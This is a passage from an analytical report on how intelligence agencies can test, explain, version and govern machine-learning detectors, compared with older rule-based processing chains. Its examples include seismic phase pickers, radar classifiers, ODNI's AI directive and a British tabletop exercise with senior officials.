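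Networks also reproduced the habits of the agencies whose picks they were trained on. Those trained on NEIC's picks placed arrivals too early when tested on GEOFON's, and those trained on GEOFON's placed them too late when tested on NEIC's. This suggests that the two agencies judge the start of a wave differently.

The conventional picker was competitive on clear signals but made more large errors on noisy ones. At NEIC, conventional software finds possible arrivals, and neural networks then refine the timing and identify the type of wave.

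### Newer tests, and nuclear explosions

The problem with distant earthquakes has persisted. In *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.6 million recordings of distant earthquakes, with analysts' picks, from a network of stations that moved across the United States. They tested the Californian version of PhaseNet on these recordings, then trained new versions on them. They counted a pick as correct if it fell within a tenth of a second of the analyst's.

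| Version of PhaseNet | Share of its picks that were right | Share of the analysts' picks that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on northern California | 60.3% | 4.1% |
| Same size, trained on distant earthquakes | 40.3% | 34.5% |
| 120 times larger, trained on distant earthquakes | 46.6% | 42.5% |

The Californian version's main fault was that it missed 96 per cent of the arrivals. The few picks it made were fairly accurate, so someone who saw only its output would not have known how many it had missed. Retraining recovered many of the missed arrivals, but a larger share of the picks were wrong. Making the network 120 times larger helped a little more.

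Two features of the test exaggerate the failure. A tenth of a second is a strict limit for distant earthquakes. PhaseNet's average error on them in Münchmeyer's comparison was 0.58 seconds, even after suitable training. Ma and colleagues also had only one direction of ground motion for each recording and filled the other two with zeros. The Californian network was trained on all three, so it was tested under two unfamiliar conditions at once.

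Chance also affects such scores. Myren, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty*, point out that the same network trained twice on the same data will score differently, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. To measure this, they drew 12 random selections of Italian earthquakes and trained PhaseNet on each one four times, from different starting weights. They trained it on central Italy and tested it on the north and south, since a random split can put nearly identical recordings in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score.

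These results bear only indirectly on the detection of nuclear tests, because all three teams used earthquake recordings. Myren and colleagues, who mostly work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, mention explosions only as events that phase picking helps to locate and characterise. The earthquakes in Ma's test lay roughly 3,300 to 10,600 kilometres from the stations, about the range at which American seismologists recorded Soviet tests. The result is therefore a warning against using a regional picker to detect tests at that range, but it provides no error rate for explosions. A picker also does not estimate yield, which is still calculated from the size of the wave and a formula fitted for the test site.

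### A rule that nobody can explain

The most familiar proposed difference, that learned detectors cannot be explained, is also the easiest to overstate. Specialists could explain a radar library, whereas nobody can explain the rule that PhaseNet follows. But older processing chains sometimes lacked an explanation too, like the program whose author left no reason for multiplying by 0.83, and some learned rules can be explained, like a short decision tree that a specialist can read.

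Ellison instead separates outputs that automate work analysts could have done themselves from outputs they could not have produced, and he argues that the latter need a more demanding form of scrutiny. This distinction does not match the one between written and learned rules. For example, PhaseNet's rule is learned, but the network does a job that seismologists do by hand.

The rest of a processing chain can be explained even if one step cannot. After a neural network picks the arrival times of waves, seismologists accept a detection only if the times at several stations fit a single event. If two stations are 240 kilometres apart and waves travel between them at six kilometres a second, picks of the same wave cannot differ by more than 40 seconds. Seismologists can apply this check without knowing how the network made the picks. The check is weaker for some newer pickers. PhaseNO, evaluated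 in *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)* (2025), reads several stations together, so it may already have used the agreement that the check relies on.

People who complain that they cannot understand a system may also be unaware of an existing explanation. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper describe a junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier who reported a dangerous aircraft that could not have been there. The software followed a simple written rule, which the sailor did not know, of labelling each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out.

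People can explain much more about a radar library than about a large network, but the difference is one of degree, because some older processing chains could not be explained and some learned detectors can be.

### Failures that no theory predicts

Critics of the Nevada formula could use physics to anticipate that it would overestimate yields in Kazakhstan. A neural network has no formula that they could analyze in that way.

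The physics of the signal still applies, however. Seismologists know that waves from distant earthquakes oscillate more slowly, which is reason enough to distrust a detector trained only on nearby ones. Münchmeyer and colleagues also identified the cause of such a failure and partly corrected it by changing the sampling rate, without knowing the rule the network had learned.

Theory is less useful for estimating how large the failure will be. A seismologist could calculate how far the Nevada formula would overestimate a Soviet test. With PhaseNet, a seismologist could warn that distant earthquakes would cause trouble, but could hardly have worked out without testing the network that it would find 4.1 per cent of the arrivals.

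Theory does not help with a fault like EQTransformer's, which came from how someone had cut up the recordings, though a person who knew the collection well might have foreseen it. Older chains also had faults unrelated to the physics of the signal, such as the memory failure that spoiled the Vela satellite's recordings. And no physical theory predicted when a phone would change hands, so the NSA's classifier was no worse in this respect than the older selector chain. This candidate is a difference of degree, and it is larger for measurements governed by physics than for human behaviour.

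### Between the tested cases

A signature library identifies a radar mode by its ranges of frequency, pulse interval and pulse width. If a tester confirms that the program matches one signal at the bottom of all three ranges and another at the top, the program will also match every signal in between. A neural network that labels both signals correctly may still mislabel one halfway between them.

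The network's arithmetic does limit how fast its output can change as its input changes. If a network has ten layers and each can at most double a difference in its input, the whole network can magnify that difference by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This limit is far too loose for most purposes. Engineers can calculate tighter limits for small networks, but the computation required rises steeply as networks grow.

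Designers can also rule out particular kinds of misbehaviour in advance. Because PhaseNet's view is limited to four seconds, it could not have learned EQTransformer's shortcut from any training data. Such a constraint provides assurance that does not depend on testing, but only against faults that the designers thought of.

The library's guarantee also covers only the label the program assigns, not whether that label is correct, because an unknown type of radar with values in the middle of the ranges would match just as well. The older chains included human judgement, which comes with no such guarantee. Nobody could have deduced how a tired linguist would translate one message from how he had translated two similar ones.

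Compared with the older chains as a whole, this is again a difference of degree. Compared with a signature library alone, it is close to a difference in kind, because a network large enough to read raw waveforms has no comparable guarantee in practice. More test recordings would give a better estimate of how often the network errs, but they would not provide that guarantee.

### A new version changes every output

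When a specialist adds a radar to a library, the change affects only signals near the new entry, and the specialist can list them. Retraining a network adjusts every weight and may change any label, including labels for radars unrelated to the reason for retraining.

An update can change which signals a detector gets wrong without changing its published error rate. Suppose that the old and new versions are each right on 98 per cent of the same 10,000 recordings. If their errors do not overlap, the new version gets 200 recordings wrong that the old one got right, and 200 right that the old one got wrong. An analyst who had learned from experience which reports to doubt would now doubt the wrong ones. Myren's point about chance makes this worse, because even retraining on exactly the same data can produce a different detector.

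Some older chains had the same property. When the CIA revised its method in 1986, estimates of Soviet yields all fell by about 20 per cent. Changing one constant in a formula changes every result that depends on it. But the yields moved in the same direction and by an amount anyone could calculate, so analysts could correct their old figures by hand.

For a network, the agency has to do the correction by machine. It can keep the old version, run the old and new versions on an archive of past signals, and list every label that differs for specialists to examine before the new version goes into service. It can also choose not to retrain, since a network with fixed weights doesn't change by itself. Agencies have sometimes lacked the storage, records and patience these measures need, but nothing about learned detectors makes the measures impossible. The difference is one of degree, and careful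 management can remove most of it.

### Defending a single result

An analyst who doubts a report wants to know why that particular signal got its label. Ellison warns that estimates of this sort tend to be better for the average of a group than for any individual case, so a good overall score gives only limited reassurance about that report.

Several techniques now give a partial answer. In one, an engineer alters the input and watches the output. For a PhaseNet pick, the engineer could silence the recording one second at a time and note how far the probability of a P wave falls. If it collapses only when the engineer removes the wave, the pick depended on the wave. If it also collapses when the engineer removes noise from several seconds earlier, the pick depended partly on noise, which it should not. However, a recording with a silent gap may be unlike anything in the training data, so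 the network's response to it may not be typical.

Another technique divides a score among the features that produced it, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. In an invented example, a classifier gives a phone a courier score of 0.1 with no information, 0.5 with only the phone's travel, 0.3 with only its frequent changes of SIM card, and 0.9 with both. Adding travel raises the score by 0.4 if travel comes first (from 0.1 to 0.5) and by 0.6 if it comes second (from 0.3 to 0.9), so its share is the average, 0.5. The share for SIM changes is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.3. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.8. With 80 features there are about 10²⁴ possible combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them.

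An explanation like this could have helped in a case like Zaidan's. An analyst who learned that travel produced most of the score, and who knew that the man was a reporter, would have had good reason to discount it. The explanation is useful because the analyst can interpret travel. For a network that reads raw waveforms, the same technique might show that the readings between the eleventh and twelfth seconds mattered most. A specialist would then know where to look, but would not have the kind of reason a radar specialist gives when pointing out that the pulse interval rules out type B. Current techniques can often identify which parts of an input influenced a large network's output, but they are much less dependable at explaining why.

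The specialist does not always need to know how the network reached its result, however. In one of Münchmeyer's examples, all the networks placed a P wave half a second before the human analyst had. The researchers filtered out the low frequencies, re-examined the trace and concluded that the analyst had probably been late. They could defend the networks' result from the recording alone. Wherever a specialist can examine the same signal and reach an independent view, the loss is one of degree, because someone can still defend the result without explaining how the network reached it.

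The case is different when no specialist can see what the detector has found. Suppose a network is said to tell two radars of the same model apart by faint irregularities in their pulses, but experts who study the recordings find no difference. Nobody can then defend a particular identification by pointing to the network's rule or to the signal, and the tester can only cite the detector's past score.

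Instruments such as the Geiger counter have always revealed things that people cannot perceive, but physicists can explain how a Geiger counter works, and that explanation supports each reading. No one knows the physical link between the radar network's input and its findings, and no trained observer can see those findings in the signal. With current methods, this is a difference in kind, but only for detectors whose findings no one can check by examining the signal. The NSA's courier classifier falls somewhere in between, because analysts could inspect a phone's movements but could not tell from them whether its owner was a courier.

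Users in the field seem to care about this. Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from people in naval intelligence about an automated tool that had gained or lost their trust. Understanding the tool mattered in eight, including all five in which trust was lost. The sample is small, and the stories concern trust, not accuracy. In one, a SIGINT collector who understood a system's weaknesses stopped relying on it to classify signals and instead used it to point out signals that a person might have missed, which he could then examine himself.

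### Open-ended text

The detectors discussed so far choose from a list or produce a number. A language model, a network trained to continue text, can translate an intercept, summarise fifty reports or describe a radar's behaviour in a paragraph. A tester can make a complete table of how often a radar detector confuses each type of radar with each other type, but can't do the same for a language model's paragraphs, because nobody can list every paragraph it might write.

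Testers can check a summary statement by statement, but small error rates add up. If a summary contains ten statements, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. This kind of check also misses whatever the summary leaves out. A reader could have verified every sentence in the NSA's chronology of the Gulf of Tonkin without discovering the reports it omitted.

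The Tonkin case also provides the best objection to treating this as new. People wrote that chronology, and a person changed a reference to two dead sailors into one to two sunk ships. Linguists and reporting officers have always turned signals into open-ended prose, and agencies never had a complete table of those writers' errors either. Language models mostly take over work from human writers, and they look different in kind when they are compared with radar libraries instead.

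Language models do seem to lack one form of assurance that a human linguist offers. A supervisor can ask a linguist why she chose "ships", and her answer, even if mistaken or self-serving, is testimony from the person who made the choice. A language model's answer to the same question is more generated text, which may be plausible but is not guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced the translation. For a translation this matters less than it appears to, because another linguist can return to the recording, just as seismologists can return to a trace. Language models therefore differ from the older chains in degree wherever someone can compare the text with its source, and the comparison becomes harder as the sources multiply.

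An agency can also restrict the model's output by requiring it to choose from a fixed list, such as "two ships", "two people" or "unclear", and to mark the words in the intercept that the choice depends on. The output is then a label again, so testers can measure how often it is wrong.

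## What assurance agencies now ask of learned detectors

Agencies are more likely to restrict a model's output to a fixed list, keep its old versions and have specialists re-examine doubtful recordings when a rule requires it, because all three take time and staff. American intelligence agencies have such rules, but in June 2026 President Donald Trump withdrew the documents that some of them depended on. In Britain, researchers proposed a formal scheme for approving AI systems after watching senior officials scrutinise a fictitious classifier much more closely than they usually scrutinise their sources.

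### What analysts have to disclose

American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine standards for their assessments. The agencies adopted common standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. According to *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, analysts must describe in detail the sources and methods behind a judgment, including their strengths, limitations and possible biases.

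The duty is the same whether a specialist, a formula or a neural network produced the result. But it falls on the analyst at the end of the chain, who usually knows least about the processing and cannot, for example, disclose a close second match that the single-source report left out.

The article proposes that analysts also disclose the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts (the written instructions a user gives a language model) and their reasons for choosing the model. This would help readers of a summary written by a language model more than readers of radar reports, because a radar classifier receives a recording and no prompt. The list also omits the tool's error rate and the conditions in which the tool was tested. The article is more useful on presentation, warning that a very polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. For example, a radar's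 position might appear on a commander's tablet as a sharp dot, without the error ellipse that the specialist calculated.

### The American directive on AI

The main American rules on AI in intelligence work are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI that the agencies develop, buy or use. The Director of National Intelligence signed it on 17 January 2025, and ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect new executive orders.

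Several of its rules provide assurance that older processing chains lacked. Each agency must enter its models in a central registry, audit them periodically, and keep testing them for unexpected shifts in performance. Before accepting a model, the agency must check that it suits the intended use. ODNI is to set minimum standards for documenting training data. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings.

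ODNI also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. That exception could cover much of the processing discussed here, since agencies keep the details of technical collection secret. A reader who gets the notice learns that AI was involved, but the directive's policy section does not require a report to include the system's error rate or the conditions in which it was tested.

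Other rules leave the agencies a good deal of discretion. An agency may decide how often to test a model, and its own staff review the audits. It may also waive the minimum risk practices, provided it reports the waiver to the chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies within three days. ODNI's privacy officer provides some outside oversight and must report to the director on AI oversight at least once a year.

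Agencies must give 30 days' notice of an expected model change only if it could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade an assigned intelligence function. A retrained detector can make different mistakes at the same error rate, so an official who looked only at that rate might reasonably conclude that replacing the old version required no notice.

The directive mostly exempts free, publicly available AI that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. It would cover a custom radar classifier, but mostly not an analyst's use of a free public chatbot, provided that other laws and policies allowed that use.

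### What changed in June 2026

Some of these rules depended on an earlier policy. In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and his administration published a separate framework with it. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy rights, the framework prohibited some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

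The framework is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", as Executive Gov reported. The White House's own account confirms the withdrawal. EPIC, which opposes the change, says the new memorandum contains no comparable framework for protecting rights.

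Parts of the 2025 directive now rely on a withdrawn policy. In them, ODNI told the agencies to assess the impact of their AI in line with the 2024 documents and to build a common risk framework around the practices set out there. The directive itself sets out the rules on the registry, audits, testing and notices to recipients, so these make sense without the 2024 framework. The reported phrase "associated guidance" leaves it unclear whether the president also meant to withdraw any of the directive, which ODNI issued partly to carry out the old memorandum.

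According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, the memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. It also called for a plan that should include a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. Such a range could help with independent testing, because outside evaluators rarely have access to classified recordings.

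Congress has also written some requirements into law, which a president cannot repeal by memorandum. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, which reproduces and summarises the statute, intelligence agencies must have policies on documentation for audits and on testing for attacks and other weaknesses. The policies must also cover tools bought from outside suppliers and require agencies to track linked systems when a model changes. A chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies must set testing standards according to risk. Tracking linked systems is useful when a radar classifier feeds other programs, because a new version of the classifier could alter their results even if no one has changed the programs themselves.

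Outside suppliers now matter more. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of the June memorandum, reports that in May the Defense Department agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. MeriTalk adds that agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

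That speed is hard to combine with testing. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every three months, and an agency needs two months to test each version on recordings with known answers. If the agency adopts each version at once, it uses a tested model only a third of the time. If it waits for the results, its model is always at least two months old. Waiting seems better for a detector whose results feed into warnings, but an agency under orders to speed up adoption may not wait.

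### An exercise with sixteen officials

The fullest evidence of what senior officials ask of a learned detector comes from Britain. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports the study's findings from June 2023 to January 2024.

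The researchers reviewed the published literature and consulted a few academic and industry experts. They then held interviews or focus groups with 30 people from British intelligence and assessment bodies and elsewhere in government. Finally, they ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies talked through their decisions in an imagined election security scenario. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier. The classifier and its results were fictitious but technically plausible.

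The officials examined the model's results much more closely than they typically would other sources. All were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation by methods that people could follow. A minority wanted more technical detail, such as the model's past performance, training and evaluation. One official could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model".

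They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. They would have used the classifier's results to start an investigation or direct further collection, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. This is close to the earlier proposal to treat a label only as a lead when the signal falls outside the tested conditions.

They also suggested comparing the classifier's results with open sources and secret intelligence. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an analyst would first need to know which data the classifier had used.

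The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew most led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it, and one participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to decide confidently. The 16 participants' opinions were therefore not independent. Participants also knew that researchers were observing them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. Officials may ask more questions than usual when they know that researchers are studying trust in AI.

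The exercise also had no comparison group of officials who received the same conclusions from an intercept or an informant, so the finding that AI received extra scrutiny depends on a general idea of what officials normally ask. A follow-up could give all officials the same assessment and stated error rate, attributing it to a classifier for a random half and to human specialists for the rest. If officials demanded more from the classifier, the label alone would explain the difference.

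### Prudence or a double standard

The extra scrutiny can be defended as prudent. Decision-makers usually take an assessment's confidence ratings at face value because they trust the procedures behind it, such as checking sources and having colleagues challenge drafts. But Hughes and colleagues found no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems within the British government. The officials may have been asking questions about AI that they assumed someone had already answered for other sources.

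A short record is also a reason for caution. If a classifier has been right in 18 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 68 to 99 per cent. Machine-learning models also tend to get worse as conditions change from those in their training data. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found such deterioration in 91 per cent of cases. A good test result from two years ago may therefore overstate a model's current accuracy, even if nobody has altered the model.

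Asking more of learned detectors than of older processing chains is arguably a double standard, because many of the older chains had no trials. If 18 successes in 20 trials justify suspicion, an untested method justifies more. MASINT, for example, had no central evaluation in 1997. Officials who question a classifier's training data but accept a yield estimate without asking about its calibration are relying on familiarity, which is weak evidence of reliability.

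The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees British assessments, and the director of GCHQ took a more even-handed position in their foreword to the study. They wrote that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply just as much to AI systems as to traditional sources. Two official inquiries into the Iraq war support them. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key British judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them, and Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report emphasised that decision-makers must understand how robust their evidence is. By that standard, the officials in the exercise asked the right questions, but it would be a mistake to ask them only about AI.

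Prudence is the stronger explanation where an established source has better assurance. For example, a tested and accredited method of measuring coordinates deserves fewer questions than an unfamiliar classifier. The difference in treatment is hard to justify where nobody has measured the older method's errors either. The officials in the exercise could not easily have told which case applied, because the reports they normally receive do not describe how the processing was tested.

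Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes part of everyday life, so that special briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That would be reasonable if officials asked for less because the test record had grown, but using a chatbot at home every day doesn't teach them anything about how a radar classifier performs on a new receiver.

### Accreditation and the single confidence rating

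Hughes and colleagues recommended that Britain accredit the AI systems used in intelligence analysis and assessment. A national scheme would confirm that a system meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its makers have recorded its biases and what they did about them. Each intelligence or assessment organisation would then approve the system for a particular problem, using a process that the national scheme had accredited. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets professional standards for British analysts, would help write the requirements, and technical experts from across government would do the testing.

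The design resembles the older American scheme for coordinate mensuration, in which an outside body accredited the tool and the programme that used it. Splitting the work between two levels suits learned detectors, because the same network can perform well on one region's radars and badly on another's. Credibility is hardest to establish for a system built for one narrow purpose, and participants in the study asked how such a model could earn it without a record of dependable results. A national certificate would reassure them about the model's security and documentation, but only tests on that narrow problem could show how often it errs.

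The American directive, signed nine months later, has something close to the local level of the British proposal, because each agency must approve a model for its particular use. The directive's central registry records which models exist but does not certify them, and its policy section provides for no outside body to accredit an agency's testing. So if an agency chose easy test cases, it might never hear about it from anyone else.

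The British study also considered how to tell decision-makers about a model's uncertainty. Analysts would receive detailed measures, including error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine them into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help them choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick, a British scale that gives phrases such as "likely" a fixed numerical range, and state their overall confidence.

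A single rating suits readers with little time, but it can hide the fact that matters most. Suppose that 5 per cent of an agency's test recordings come from mobile radars. Detector P is wrong on 5 per cent of the recordings of every kind of radar, while Detector Q is wrong on every mobile radar and right on all the others. Both are 95 per cent accurate, and if both have been equally steady for three years, they get the same rating. Yet a report from Q that a mobile radar has appeared, or that none has, would be worthless. The analyst who assigned the rating could see this in the detailed measures, but a minister would see only the rating.

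Hughes and colleagues partly address the problem by proposing layers of detail. They suggest a main assessment readable by anyone, a technical annex on the model's performance available on request, and optional expert briefings just before important decisions. However, a minister who does not know that Q fails on mobile radars has no particular reason to ask for its annex, so the analyst would have to put such a limitation in the main text.

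Britain and the United States differ on whether to disclose the use of AI. ODNI's default is to tell recipients. Most participants in the British study thought that final assessments would rarely need more than a statement that AI had played a part, and Hughes and colleagues did not think every use needed even that. They worried that details might overload readers or lead them to give an AI result too much weight. In the exercise, however, the officials who knew that AI was involved became more cautious. Neither approach gives readers a measure of the AI's reliability unless the notice includes an error rate.

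### Training analysts, delegating to machines and the pressure for speed

Any annex or error rate needs a reader who can use it. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that analysts need training to evaluate the results of AI tools but do not need to learn to build or operate them. He wants them to be able to answer three sets of questions:

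- What kinds of question can the tool address, and do they match what the decision-maker needs to know?
- On what data did its makers train it, and how closely does that data resemble the present case?
- What does the output represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or a cause), and what limits its accuracy?

Ellison does not think analysts can leave these questions to specialists, because the people who develop and operate AI tools may have a financial or professional interest in exaggerating what the tools can do. He also warns that people examine a result less carefully when it agrees with what they expected. That warning fits the Tonkin case, where officials who expected an attack accepted a faulty translation that seemed to confirm one.

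His argument has a limit, though, because an analyst can ask what data a classifier learned from, but only the people who built or tested it can answer. Without records, trained analysts would know what information they lacked but could not get it. Training would still help them notice when nobody has an answer, and they could then give the report less weight. Ellison also points out that intelligence questions often concern events without precedent, for which no comparable data may exist. A detector's test record would then be of little help in judging the case at hand, even to an analyst who understood it well.

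Writers published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence ask instead how far intelligence work can be handed over. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot attend another government's private meetings or inspect its missiles, so they delegate both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service.

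On this view, letting a detector identify a radar is one more delegation in a long series. ODNI's rules let an analyst reject the detector's findings, but if nobody can explain the label, the analyst has to base the rejection on test results or another look at the signal.

Others are more worried about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that the agencies risk becoming obsolete before they realise it unless they rethink their whole craft around software. Schlickenmaier divides the idea into six forms and proposes investments and policy changes to support them. One reason to hurry, according to The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft, is that decision-makers can now buy analysis from commercial companies, so the share of their information that comes from the agencies is shrinking fast.

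*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the June issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns of the opposite danger, that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The models also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Wrong radar reports already read as fluently as right ones, but generative AI presents its argument as confidently as its result, and colleagues may pass on an explanation that none of them has checked.

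These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can adopt detectors quickly and still keep a record of each result. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the analyst's work, including the alternative hypotheses and the weighing of sources, which finished reports usually omit. AI tools would make it practical to record every step. The reader of the Tonkin translation needed to know that the linguists had tossed a coin, and such a log would have shown it. A log would help less with a neural network, because it could preserve the recording, the model version and the score, but not the reason for the score, which nobody knows.

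### The same record for a library and a network

The proposals and rules mainly concern what an agency could record about a particular result. Suppose an agency fills in the same short form twice for the report that radar A is transmitting from the northern coast, once where a program matched the signal to a signature library and once where a neural classifier labelled it. All the figures are invented, and the form for the library match is typical of a processing chain that relies on skilled people whose results nobody has counted.

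| Entry | Library match | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Blank | 3,000 recordings of 40 known radar types, from two models of receiver in three regions |
| Error rates | Blank | 2% overall; 6 of the 146 signals it labelled A came from another radar |
| Version | Library edition 12; entry for radar A last revised in March | Network version 4.2, with a list of its training recordings |
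| Answerable specialist | Named; can show how the signal fits radar A and whether it also fits B | A named official answers for using the network; nobody can explain this label |
| Recall procedure | Search the log for reports that relied on a faulty entry | Run a corrected version on the stored recordings and review every label that changes |

The library's two entries are blank through neglect, and testers could fill in both in a day by running the library program on the same 3,000 recordings. With current methods, the agency could not fill in the network's blank under "answerable specialist" however much it spent. If a person can tell the radars apart, the agency can partly make up for this by naming a specialist to check the label against the recording.

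The chance that this report is wrong differs from the network's overall error rate of 2 per cent. In the test, the network labelled 146 signals as A and was wrong about 6 of them, or about 4 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent. As with the library's overlapping entries, it also depends on how common each radar is. Suppose all six mislabelled signals came from radar B, and that radar B is three times as common on the northern coast, relative to A, as it was in the test. The network would then wrongly label about 18 signals from B as A for every 140 signals it correctly labelled A, and about 11 per cent of its reports of radar A would be wrong. The specialist could work this out for the analyst if the form gave separate counts for each type of radar as well as the overall rate.

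The recall procedures differ most when something goes wrong. Suppose a clerk typed 1,050 microseconds as the upper limit of radar A's pulse interval instead of 1,005. A search of the log would find every report of radar A that relied on an interval above 1,005. If 240 of the 2,000 reports did, the agency could withdraw them the same afternoon and leave the rest in place.

If the network turned out to mislabel signals from one receiver, nobody could tell from its weights which reports were affected. The agency would have to train a corrected version and run it on the stored recordings. If the two versions disagreed on 300 labels, some of the changes would be new mistakes, so a specialist would have to check each one, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Until the specialist finished, the agency would have to warn readers about every report from that receiver, and perhaps about other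 reports too.

ODNI's directive would require the agency to keep much of the network's record. The registry would list the model, the planned standards would cover documentation of its training data, and periodic tests could provide the error rates. The agency would not have to put those rates in the report. The directive's policy section covers accountability for inaccurate outputs and user feedback on models, but it does not tell agencies to trace and withdraw earlier reports when a model proves faulty. These measures would help somebody notice the fault but would not alert an analyst who had already relied on the model.

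The same rules may not apply to the library, because the directive defines AI as a system that, among other things, automatically builds models from what it perceives. A program that compares three measurements with a table written by specialists probably does not do that. If so, the agency would have to keep testing the network for unexpected changes in performance, but no AI rule would require it to test the library.
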